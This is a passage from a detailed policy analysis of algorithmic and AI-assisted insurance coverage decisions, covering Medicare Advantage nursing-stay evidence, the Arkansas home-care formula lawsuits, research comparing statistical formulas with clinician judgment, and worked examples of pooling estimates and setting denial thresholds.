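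By a rough calculation, serious events could be as rare as about one in every 74,000 prior authorization requests. Physicians in the survey complete an average of 40 requests a week, or about 1,900 in a 48-week year. At least one earlier edition asked whether prior authorization had *ever* led to a serious event, so the answers may cover many years. The calculation assumes that all 1,000 physicians had worked at that pace for ten years and that each of the 260 who reported harm was recalling a single case. The true rate could be many times higher, because a physician may recall several cases and never hear about others.

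The answers also vary from year to year. O'Reilly, in *1 in 3 doctors has seen prior auth lead to serious adverse*, reports that one-third of 1,001 physicians in an earlier edition of the survey had seen prior authorization lead to a serious adverse event. The share was 24% in the edition covered by Healio's *AMA* (2024). Random variation would rarely produce a nine-point drop between samples of this size. Either prior authorization became much safer in a short time, or the mix of respondents or their understanding of the question changed.

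A physician who reports an adverse event also has to guess what would have happened without the delay. Some of those patients would have gone to the hospital anyway. The survey also misses patients whom a refusal protected from a useless operation, since neither they nor their doctors would usually know it. Insurers' medical directors would probably remember more of those cases than harmful ones. The survey is good evidence that many doctors believe they have seen serious harm, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong.

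### Shorter stays in nursing facilities

Medicare Advantage members spend less time in nursing facilities than similar patients in traditional Medicare, and most studies have not found that they do worse. *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (Kumar, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) covers patients who, like the woman in the example, entered a skilled nursing facility after a hip fracture. The 75,554 Medicare Advantage members stayed 5.1 fewer days than the 212,296 patients in traditional Medicare and received 463 fewer minutes of therapy (nearly eight hours), according to Skilled Nursing News' *Despite Shorter Stays, Medicare Advantage Improved Skilled Nursing Outcomes* (2018). The Medicare Advantage members were also less likely to return to the hospital within 30 days and more likely to go home successfully.

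This comparison can't show that shorter stays are safe, because healthier people tend to choose Medicare Advantage and often leave it when they become seriously ill. Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, tried to correct for this using the growth of Medicare Advantage between 2015 and 2021. They looked for 2021 Medicare Advantage members who resembled people in traditional Medicare in 2015 and would probably still have been in traditional Medicare if Medicare Advantage had not grown. They compared the change in this group's results with the change among similar people who were in traditional Medicare in both years.

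| Outcome in the 100 days after leaving the hospital | Estimated difference under Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|
| Days in a skilled nursing facility, among patients who entered one | 6.3 fewer |
| Return to the hospital | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Death | 0.3 points lower |
| Days outside hospitals and nursing facilities | 1.9 more |
| Better daily function by the end of the nursing stay, or about 30 days into it | 2.7 points higher |

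These results make it unlikely that shorter stays do great harm to the average patient. But they depend on the groups being comparable after adjustment, which is uncertain. In the Medicare Advantage group, 44% of the 2015 patients but 21% of the 2021 patients also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Adjusting for this and other known differences reduced the estimated advantage in hospital returns from 2.5 points to 1.5. Differences the researchers couldn't measure might account for more of it.

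Harm to patients in skilled nursing facilities would also be hard to see in the figures for deaths and hospital returns, because these cover everyone who left a hospital. Only 16% of the Medicare Advantage group in 2021 went to a skilled nursing facility, so if shorter stays had raised the death rate among those patients by one percentage point, the rate for the whole group would have risen by only 0.16 points. The measure of function is specific to nursing facility patients, but it doesn't show what happened after they went home.

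An average can also hide wrong denials. Suppose 1,000 patients leave a facility early, and 23% of them would have returned to the hospital after a normal stay. For 950 of them, leaving early avoids infections and falls, and their return rate drops to 21.5%. The other 50 can't manage at home, and their return rate rises to 43%. In total, about 226 patients return to the hospital instead of 230, even though early discharge caused ten extra hospital stays among those 50.

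A policy change in Ohio allowed a cleaner but much smaller test of insurance type. In 2015, retired state employees had to belong to a Humana Medicare Advantage plan. In 2016, the state gave them an allowance to buy their own coverage, and about three-quarters moved to traditional Medicare. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues, 2024) compared retirees who had been hospitalized for a stroke or a hip or leg fracture with other Humana members in Ohio whose coverage had not changed.

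After the switch, admissions to inpatient rehabilitation rose by 9.7 percentage points from a base of 5%, which is good evidence that Medicare Advantage had been keeping some patients out of rehabilitation hospitals. Deaths and hospital returns within 30 days did not clearly change, but the sample was too small to settle the question. The estimate for deaths was consistent with a range from 1.6 fewer to 4 more per 100 patients under traditional Medicare. Thirty days is also too short to tell whether a stroke patient who missed intensive rehabilitation will walk well again.

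*Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes* (Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 107,102 home care patients in Medicare Advantage with 178,195 in traditional Medicare. The Medicare Advantage patients had fewer visits from nurses, therapists and aides, and were less likely to improve in moving around and caring for themselves. The study doesn't establish that Medicare Advantage caused these differences, and two of the researchers worked for a home care company, which earns more when insurers pay for more visits. Roy and colleagues found better function under Medicare Advantage in home care. The disagreement matters because a patient who leaves a nursing facility early often depends on home visits to finish recovering.

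Before their results appeared, Robert Burke, one of Roy's co-authors, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the most important question was whether shorter post-acute care affects long-term health. Their study measured effects over 100 days. A patient who gets home but never regains the strength to leave the house might still count as a success in this data.

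### Work and costs that fall on families

When a facility stops caring for someone who still needs help, a relative often takes over. Tachibana (2025), in *Less Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Does Not Mean Worse Health*, estimates that traditional Medicare could save $3.4 billion a year by shortening nursing stays to match Medicare Advantage, with each day valued at about $434. She also notes that incentives to reduce post-acute care shift work to unpaid relatives and friends, which the estimate doesn't count. If a nursing stay ends six days sooner, Medicare saves about $2,600. If a daughter misses six days of work at $200 a day to look after her mother, she loses $1,200, nearly half of what Medicare saves.

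A witness before the Senate HELP Committee described a man she called Jim, whose insurer stopped paying for his nursing stay. He would have owed over $3,600 to stay as long as his doctors advised, so he went home. She testified that his health suffered and that several relatives took time off work to care for him. One case can't show how common such harms are, but this one combines several that most studies measure separately or not at all.

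Families can also spend a long time trying to recover the money. Chris Comfort, chief operating officer of a hospice and palliative care hospital in the Bronx, told Ross and Herman that some Medicare Advantage patients with about three months to live face appeals that can take up to two and a half years.

### Arkansas's home care formula

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm on a known date, so the effect on patients is unusually easy to see. Arkansas Medicaid pays aides to help disabled and frail older people live at home. Nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help to allow. In January 2016 the state merged two programs into ARChoices and began using a formula to set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says CMS approved the new program on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool. ARChoices had about 8,800 people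 in it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

The Guardian's *What happened when a 'wildly irrational' algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) reports that nurses still visited, but now entered answers to 286 questions into a computer. According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), the formula scored about 60 of these items, such as fever, weight loss and ventilator use, then used a kind of flowchart to sort each person into a category with a set number of hours of care. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours a month. The formula fits on about 20 printed pages, so it was far simpler than modern AI.

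Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of help a week, the most the program allowed. Her condition had not improved when an assessor visited in 2016, but the computer's calculation reduced her hours to 32, a cut of 43%. She had to schedule bathroom trips around the aide's visits. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and had advanced dementia, went from 46 hours to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), whose lawyers represented her, reported that 47% of participants lost hours. State officials said that many others gained hours and that the nurses' decisions had been arbitrary and open to favoritism. Neither side had published data on the overall size of the changes.

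The formula came from InterRAI, a nonprofit group of health researchers. Its president, Brant Fries, testified at the trial of Jacobs's case in October 2016. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked him to work out her category from her assessment. When he did, the state discovered that it had been using the wrong calculation and agreed to restore her hours. The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out problems related to diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had disadvantaged about 19% of participants, though he disputed that it was an error, since New York uses the same version. The vendor also admitted that it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. That mistake gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

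Appeals had not exposed either problem. De Liban said only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, mostly on procedural grounds. Patients had never seen the formula, so they could not identify a coding mistake in it. The nurses could not explain the results and, according to De Liban, told patients, "It's not me; it's the computer."

The courts ruled mainly on how the state had introduced the formula. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas held that the state had not given Jacobs proper notice of the reasons for the cut, but rejected her claim that the program lacked clear standards. Seven other participants, who said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, sued in state court in January 2017, and a judge temporarily barred the state from reducing their care. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department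 of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November and agreed that the cuts caused irreparable harm. The Guardian quotes the court's description of people who had gone without baths, missed treatments and become more isolated and sicker.

In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule with adequate public notice. The state then brought the formula back through an emergency rule, and Griffen held the state in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because it considered the emergency rule properly adopted, according to Justia. No court ruled that states can't allocate care by formula. A CMS official had told Arkansas that it could not go back to letting nurses set hours at their discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

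The formula clearly caused the cut in Dobbs's hours, because her condition stayed the same while the method changed. The evidence of harm to health is strong for individual patients but incomplete for the program as a whole, since nobody appears to have compared hospital stays or deaths before and after 2016. The hours also depended on the state's budget. Fries told The Guardian that his system divides whatever budget a state provides and does not calculate how much care people need. A state that provided more money could have used the same categories without cutting anyone's hours.

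Fries had advised states to phase in the new hours gradually and to let people adjust the results, and he said Arkansas ignored him. A nurse with the power to add hours could have protected Dobbs while the state looked for the coding error. The state switched to another system in 2019, and De Liban said in The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) that its new assessment made about 30% of previously eligible participants ineligible. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three people who went without home care for several months while they appealed, Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) reports.

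### Patients whose needs are poorly recorded

Assessors' records also caused mistakes in Arkansas. One assessor noted that a person had no foot problems because the person's feet had been amputated. The answer was literally correct, and a nurse deciding the hours of care herself would have understood it, but a program that uses only the answer would treat this person like someone with healthy feet.

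Similar mistakes can affect whole groups. The Markup describes research on an Optum tool that selected patients for extra medical help. The tool predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated it as a measure of need, without using race as an input. But doctors and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Removing the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

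Optum's tool is a different program from nH Predict, and it did not decide insurance coverage. A program that forecasts length of stay could develop a similar bias if poorer patients in its database left early because they could not afford the daily charge. It would then predict shorter stays for similar patients. People with dementia or limited English may also be less able to fill gaps in their medical records. Insurers deny skilled nursing care to nursing home residents far more often than to other patients, but nobody has shown how much of that difference comes from poor records.

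The limited data on race does not suggest that Medicare Advantage is worse for Black patients in nursing facilities. Rivera-Hernandez, Chou and Kumar (2024), in *Community Discharge After Skilled Nursing Facilities Between Medicare Fee-for-Service and Medicare Advantage*, counted how many people who entered a facility in 2020 went home within 100 days and stayed out for 30 days. Under Medicare Advantage, 47.5% of Black patients and 53.3% of white patients did so. Under traditional Medicare, the figures were 34.6% and 45.9%, a gap almost twice as wide. But these are raw percentages, and they don't show whether the people who went home had enough help there.

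### Harm from care that patients don't need

A correct denial can protect a patient, for example from surgery to clean out an arthritic knee, one of the procedures in the WISeR trial. In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (2002), Bruce Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients to one of two versions of the surgery or to a sham operation in which the surgeon only made cuts in the skin. Over two years, the patients who had real surgery had no less pain and moved no better than those who had the sham operation, yet they had taken the risks of surgery, including infection and blood clots. Moseley's study shows cause more convincingly than most of the evidence on denials. Some patients with other knee problems do benefit from surgery.

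Long stays in facilities also carry risks. Patients can catch infections from one another, lose strength if they spend most of the day in bed, and miss time at home. Huckfeldt and colleagues found that Ohio retirees spent fewer days in the community during the first 30 days after a hospital stay once most of them had moved to traditional Medicare. Some may have gained from the extra rehabilitation, but the researchers could not detect a reduction in deaths or returns to the hospital. Patients in traditional Medicare without additional insurance also owe around $200 a day from day 21 of a skilled nursing stay.

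If Roy and colleagues' estimate is right, traditional Medicare pays for about six days in a nursing facility that do the average patient no measurable good. An insurer that ends such a stay has not harmed the patient, even if her therapist disagreed. It is hard to end the unneeded stays without also ending the stay of someone who cannot yet get out of bed alone.

### Denials with and without AI

No published study appears to have compared patient outcomes after AI-assisted denials with those after denials made without AI. Comparisons of Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare reflect many differences between the programs, including networks of doctors, care coordinators and payment methods. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect of requiring approval, not of how an insurer decides. The lawsuits that Mansi and Riedl collected show that patients blame these tools for serious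 harm, but lawsuits don't cover decisions that went well.

Comparing how an insurer's denied patients fared before and after it adopted AI would be misleading. If the software approves the easy requests and sends different cases to reviewers, the two groups of denied patients will differ in health from the start. A fair comparison could include everyone who made a request, but most of them would be approved either way. If 12% of patients are denied and AI raises the share of them who return to the hospital from 23% to 25%, the rate for everyone rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Researchers would need nearly half a million patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

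An insurer could instead run its software on every request and set aside the ones the software would recommend denying. The medical director would see the recommendation for a random half of these cases and only the patient's notes for the other half. Because the insurer picks the cases before dividing them, the two groups should start out equally sick. About 7,100 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of patients who return to the hospital from 23% to 25%. Researchers should also visit or call the patients to ask whether they can wash, dress and climb stairs, because someone who goes home too soon and spends months in bed may never return to the hospital.

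## How much weight a prediction deserves against the patient's own facts

Nobody has run that trial, but psychologists have compared formulas with professional judgment for more than 70 years, and the formulas usually do at least as well. An insurer that trusts a forecast over a therapist therefore has serious evidence for doing so. The therapist may still be right about the woman with the broken hip, but having met her is not a sufficient argument.

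### Formulas against professional judgment

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways to turn facts about a person into a prediction. A clinician can think the facts over, perhaps discuss them with colleagues, and reach a judgment. Or someone can put the facts into an equation or another fixed procedure, which always gives the same answer for the same facts.

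Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, wrote a 1954 book reviewing early studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. He counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one selects them (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception should have counted as a tie.

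The formulas often used less information than the people they were compared with. In 1939, counselors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. They interviewed each student and had an eight-page form and a stack of test results. A clerk put only two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The clerk's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, and the counselors' at 0.35 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences were too small to show that the equation was better, but the counselors did no better than the equation despite having much more information.

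In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison between clinicians and formulas. Both should use the same data, and the formula should be tested on cases that weren't used to build it. They counted nearly 100 studies in the social sciences, and formulas equaled or beat clinicians in virtually all of them. In one study, 29 judges used a personality test to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%, while a rule that added and subtracted five scores was right 70% of the time.

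In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the most thorough comparison of formulas and clinicians, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. These results make a formula a good starting point, but with so many near-ties, they don't show that a clinician who disagrees with one is usually wrong.

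Formulas seem to predict more accurately than clinicians because people are better at observing than at combining what they observe. In one study that Meehl described, skilled readers of interview notes rated several factors about each client. A crude formula combining these ratings correlated at 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample. When the same readers predicted progress directly, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another. For the woman with the broken hip, this is a reason to give more weight to the therapist's record of what she can do on the stairs than to the therapist's guess at a discharge date.

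Meehl thought it was too early to draw a sweeping conclusion. Nearly all his studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from severe mental illness, and he knew little about how skilled some of the clinicians were. The studies also compared clinicians and statistical methods on the same prediction, but an insurer and a therapist who disagree aren't always predicting the same thing.

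### The broken-leg exception

Meehl gave clinicians their best counterexample to relying on an equation. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. It would no longer be reasonable to expect him to go. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because few people in its data had one, so someone who knows about the leg should overrule it.

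People too often think they have found a fact that justifies overriding a prediction. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula override more of its correct predictions than its incorrect ones. In an early example from Meehl's book, fourteen counselors predicted the grades of 543 students. Those who knew an equation's predictions tended to do worse than the equation alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. Counselors who predicted badly by themselves improved when they could use the equation.

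Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and three of its 20 mistakes occur because it leaves out a decisive fact, such as a broken leg. A clinician who overrides only those three raises the total to 83. If she also overrides 17 more patients on hunches that are no better than chance, she will correct about three mistakes but make about 14 correct answers wrong, and the total will fall to about 72.

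A fact should override a forecast if the program didn't have it, someone can verify it, and it almost settles the outcome. JoAnne Barrows's case against Humana comes close to Meehl's example, because her doctor had forbidden her to put weight on a broken leg for six weeks. The three steps at the other woman's front door are weaker evidence, since many patients with steps go home on time. Her need for help getting out of bed on day 17 is much stronger evidence, because it bears directly on whether she still needs care.

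### Why a good forecast can be wrong for one patient

A forecast built from other people's records describes a group. If patients like the woman need a median of 16 days, an insurer that stopped paying for all of them on day 16 would stop too early for about half, even if the forecast of the median was perfect. If 16 days is the mean, somewhat fewer than half need longer, because a few very long stays pull the mean up.

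Statisticians call a program calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, of the patients it gives a 30% risk, 30% have the event. This guarantees little about any one patient. Humpherys and Jones (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* that a program that gives every patient the population's average risk is perfectly calibrated, although it ignores everything about them.

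A forecast made at admission also goes out of date. Suppose the stays of similar patients follow a bell curve with a mean of 16 days and a standard deviation of six, so about two-thirds last between 10 and 22 days. About 43% of these patients are still in the facility after day 17, and this group stays about 21 days on average. The woman's forecast should therefore have risen to about 21 days by day 17, even without any information from her notes.

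Sometimes the decisive fact is missing from the data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a score that emergency doctors use for patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The score doesn't include blood thinners, which can make such bleeding much worse. A patient who rarely sees doctors may also have no record of taking them, but a doctor can ask. Programs that read full clinical notes could find some of these missing facts, though only if someone has written them down.

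The forecast may also predict something that doesn't decide coverage. It estimates how long a patient is likely to stay, but Medicare's test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Level of care requirement* (2017), is whether she needs skilled care every day.

The patient also doesn't have to be getting better to qualify. The Social Security Administration's manual (2022) gives the example of a dying cancer patient who needs daily skilled care to relieve fluid build-up and protect the skin. That patient can qualify with little or no potential for rehabilitation. nH Predict estimates how much function a patient may regain. Under the manual's rule, a low estimate is not a reason to stop paying for therapy if the patient needs daily skilled care to keep the abilities she has.

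### Pooling the forecast and the therapist's estimate

If the forecast and the therapist both estimate the same thing, an insurer can average the two estimates instead of choosing between them, giving more weight to the one that is usually closer to the actual outcome.

Take a 78-year-old man who also broke his hip. The software forecasts that he will need daily skilled care for 14 days, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of six days around the truth. His therapist estimates 22 days, with a standard deviation of four. These numbers are invented. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is proportional to one divided by its squared standard deviation:

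weight on the forecast = (1/6²) ÷ (1/6² + 1/4²) ≈ 0.31

pooled estimate = 0.31 × 14 + 0.69 × 22 ≈ 19.5 days

The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 3.3 days, so it is more reliable than either estimate alone. The forecast is worth including even though it is less accurate than the therapist's estimate, because it adds separate evidence.

The weights depend only on how accurate the forecast and the therapist have each been. If the forecast's standard deviation were four days and the therapist's were six, the combined estimate would be 16.5 days. Neither insurers nor facilities seem to publish the figures needed to tell which case is more realistic.

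The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. The therapist and the software may rely on the same mistaken admission note, or the therapist may have seen the forecast and moved her estimate toward it, in which case averaging the two counts the forecast twice. If the errors have correlation ρ, the weight on the forecast becomes (16 − 24ρ) ÷ (52 − 48ρ).

| Assumption about the two estimates | Weight on the forecast | Pooled estimate | Standard deviation |
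|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no bias | 31% | 19.5 days | 3.3 days |
| Errors correlated at 0.3 | 23% | 20.1 days | 3.7 days |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 14% | 20.9 days | 3.9 days |
| Independent, after removing a therapist's bias of 4 days too long | 31% | 16.8 days | 3.3 days |
| Independent, after removing a forecast's bias of 3 days too short | 31% | 20.5 days | 3.3 days |

As the correlation rises, the forecast adds less new information, and the therapist, who is more accurate, gets more of the weight. At a correlation of two-thirds, the forecast gets no weight. Above that, the formula gives it negative weight and puts the answer beyond 22 days. A correlation that high is hard to estimate well, so it would be safer to use the therapist's figure.

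Both biases in the table are plausible. The therapist works for a facility that may earn money from each extra day, and the software may have learned from stays that insurers cut short. Averaging doesn't remove a bias. If the therapist's estimates run four days too long and nobody corrects them, the pooled estimate will be almost three days too long.

To correct a bias, someone has to compare past estimates with the date each patient stopped needing daily skilled care. The discharge date is a poor measure of this because it often depends on payment. An independent clinician could instead examine a sample of patients every few days and record when each one stopped needing that care.

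### How sure an insurer should be before it denies

An estimate of 19.5 days doesn't settle what to do on day 17, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the patient still needs the care, *c* the cost of approving care he doesn't need, and *L* the loss from denying care he does need. Approval is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Denial is a mistake with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *pL*. Denial is the better choice only if

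*pL* < (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* < *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*)

If a wrongful denial is four times as bad as a needless approval, the insurer should keep paying as long as the chance that the patient still needs the care is at least 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied the same reasoning to treatment in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980).

For the man with the broken hip, and assuming bell curves, the three estimates give the following results.

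| Evidence | Chance that he needs care beyond day 17 | Day when that chance falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 31% | 19 |
| Forecast and therapist pooled | 78% | 22 |
| Therapist alone | 89% | 25 |

Even taken alone, the forecast would not justify stopping payment on day 17. Assuming a bell curve around the forecast, he has a 50% chance of needing more care on the forecast date, so an insurer that uses that date as its cutoff treats a wrongful denial as no worse than a needless approval.

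Insurers may act this way because they don't bear the whole loss. If *L* is four times *c* but the insurer counts only a quarter of *L*, perhaps because the rest falls on the patient and his family, its own threshold is 0.5. Appeals lower *L* when they restore payment quickly, but few patients appeal. *L* is also uncertain, because research on how wrong decisions affect patients gives no reliable average. *L* also differs between a man with two sons at home and a woman who lives alone.

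An insurer can also approve a few days and then reassess the patient. At about $434 a day, two needless weeks cost roughly $6,000 and three needless days about $1,300. If a wrongful denial costs $24,000, the threshold for approval is 20% when the only alternative to denial is two more weeks, but about 5% when the insurer can approve three days and reassess. Short extensions are therefore worth approving on much weaker evidence, as long as the insurer extends again when the patient still needs care. Frequent reviews also add paperwork for the therapist and worry for the family.

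By day 17, someone can also examine the patient. Checking whether he can get out of bed and walk safely will usually move *p* much closer to 0 or 1 than a better forecast could. CMS already requires a reassessment before an insurer ends a stay, and this reassessment is most useful when *p* is near the threshold.

Under Medicare law, a patient who meets the criteria is entitled to coverage however much it costs, so the decision doesn't depend on weighing *c* against *L*. The threshold matters when the insurer is unsure whether the patient meets the criteria. In a fast-track appeal, the insurer has the burden of proof. If that means showing it is more likely than not that the patient no longer qualifies, the legal threshold is 0.5, which protects the patient less than a threshold of 0.2.

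### Sending insurers the full probabilities

An insurer can't apply a threshold if the software gives only the most likely answer. Humpherys, a mathematician, and Jones, a physician, describe an invented patient who comes to an emergency room with chest discomfort. An AI program names acid reflux as the most likely cause. Even if that is correct, the patient may still be in serious danger.

| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
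|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| All causes | 100% | 5.57% | 55.7 |

The overall risk is 5.57%, the average of the five risks weighted by their probabilities. This is more than 50 times the risk for a patient who really has reflux.

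Suppose the doctor requests a scan to rule out the serious causes, and the insurer covers it when the 30-day risk is at least 2%. If the request includes all five probabilities, the insurer approves it. If the request lists only the diagnosis code for reflux, the insurer calculates a risk of 0.1% and denies it. The result is also 0.1% if the request lists reflux and muscle pain and the software rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Coding only the serious causes would inflate the risk to about 18%, so the choice of codes can lead to either approval or denial.

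Humpherys and Jones recommend at least including in the request how much probability it leaves out. If the insurer knows that the missing 30% belongs to conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate a total risk between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve. They also criticize rules that cover a scan only if a serious cause is more likely than not. The three serious causes add up to 30%, so an insurer following such a rule would refuse this patient too.

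Length-of-stay forecasts have the same problem. Suppose two patients are each forecast to stay 16 days, but the standard deviation of stays is two days in the first patient's group and ten in the second's. The chance of needing care beyond day 20 is about 2% for the first patient and 34% for the second. With a threshold of 20%, the insurer could stop paying for the first and should keep paying for the second. A medical director who sees only "16 days" can't tell the two cases apart.

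Passing on probabilities helps only if they are right for the people the insurer covers. Humpherys and Jones give an example from breast imaging. A program built in a setting where 10% of scans belong in the more suspicious of two categories gives one scan a 30% chance of belonging there. At a clinic where 40% of scans belong in that category, the correct probability for the same scan would be 72%.

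The calculation also assumes that a condition is equally dangerous for everyone who has it. If this patient's dissection would be worse than most, the 5.57% is too low, and the weighted average can be further from the truth than a well-chosen single label. The paper's examples are all hypothetical, and it doesn't test whether insurers or doctors make better decisions when they see probabilities. Doctors who want approval could learn to exaggerate the probabilities of serious conditions, so insurers would have to compare the reported probabilities with what later happened to the patients.

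### Testing whether clinicians know something the formula doesn't

Pooling assumes that the clinician's estimate contains information the formula lacks. Alur and colleagues devised a way to check this that works even if the clinician is less accurate than the formula. That can easily happen, because a clinician may notice something important that the formula doesn't include, but weigh it crudely and be inconsistent about everything else.

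The test starts with pairs of patients who are identical in every fact the formula uses. Suppose the doctor admitted one patient in a pair to the hospital and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need the hospital. No formula limited to those facts could tell the two apart. If the doctor couldn't either, she would have picked the right patient only half the time. The researchers take many such pairs, randomly swap the doctor's two decisions in some of them, and count the errors. They repeat this 1,000 times. If the real decisions almost always have fewer errors than the swapped ones, the doctors must have known something the formula didn't.

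Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. The formula was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending someone home as a mistake if the patient died or came back to the hospital within those 30 days.

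Swapping the decisions within 1,000 matched pairs changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs. In the rest, the doctor had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. Swapping added errors in 42 of the 44 pairs and removed them in two. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions was likely to match that record by chance. The doctors had useful information beyond the nine facts, even though their decisions were correct only 55% of the time and several simple cutoffs on the score did better.

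The doctors' low figure results mostly from caution. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 patients, of whom about 420 had a bad outcome. The last column counts each missed patient as equal to four needless admissions, the same ratio as in the threshold example.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Patients wrongly sent home | Needless admissions | Total cost, in needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
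| Doctors | 55% | 4 | 441 | 457 |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 60% | 8 | 389 | 421 |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 66% | 13 | 331 | 383 |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 | 545 |

The cutoff with the most correct decisions also leads to the most harm, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who were in danger. The doctors don't do best either, since they would do better than a cutoff of 2 only if missing a patient in danger were more than ten times as harmful as a needless admission. The most promising policy is probably to use the score for most patients and ask the doctor about those where her judgment adds the most.

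Finding those patients is harder than showing that they exist. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine facts into 669 groups. Most groups had only a handful of people, too few to tell where the doctors were doing well. The researchers then grouped patients whom no formula in a family of simple formulas could usefully tell apart. That left seven groups, few enough to decide for each whether to ask the doctor or rely on the score. A companion paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), reports that algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgment can improve predictions for particular cases that one can identify in advance.

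The test shows only that the doctors had extra information, not whether they should have the final word. Some of that information could be added to the formula. If the doctors did well because they asked about blood thinners, the hospital could add blood thinner use to the score, and their advantage might shrink.

The original test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. That assumption is hard to make for a nursing stay, because two more weeks of therapy may be why a patient recovers. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose help can change how a student does. Among students with the same records, the adapted test looks for a link between what the adviser did and how the student later fared. There must be such a link if advisers are choosing the right students to help, but finding one doesn't prove that they are.

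An insurer could avoid some of this problem by testing a judgment about the patient's present condition. Before the review date, the therapist would record whether the patient still needs daily skilled care, without seeing the forecast. An independent clinician would examine the patient the same day, before any decision about payment. Researchers could pair patients with identical inputs to the forecast and swap the therapist's answers within each pair. If only about 4% of pairs were informative, as in the emergency room study, 1,000 pairs would yield about 40 informative ones, enough to detect a strong advantage for the therapist but not a slight one. The insurer could run the same test on its medical directors to see whether reading the file adds anything to the forecast.

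## What happens when clinicians can override AI

A clinician may have information that a program lacks, but this helps the patient only if the clinician overrides the program in the right cases. Researchers test this by showing clinicians AI advice, leaving the decision to them and checking the result. Most experiments use written cases or stored images, but some recent trials follow real patients.

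### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A clinician with the final say can err by accepting wrong advice from the AI, which is the danger in automation bias, or by rejecting correct advice. Average accuracy does not show how often each mistake occurs, because it can rise while either remains common.

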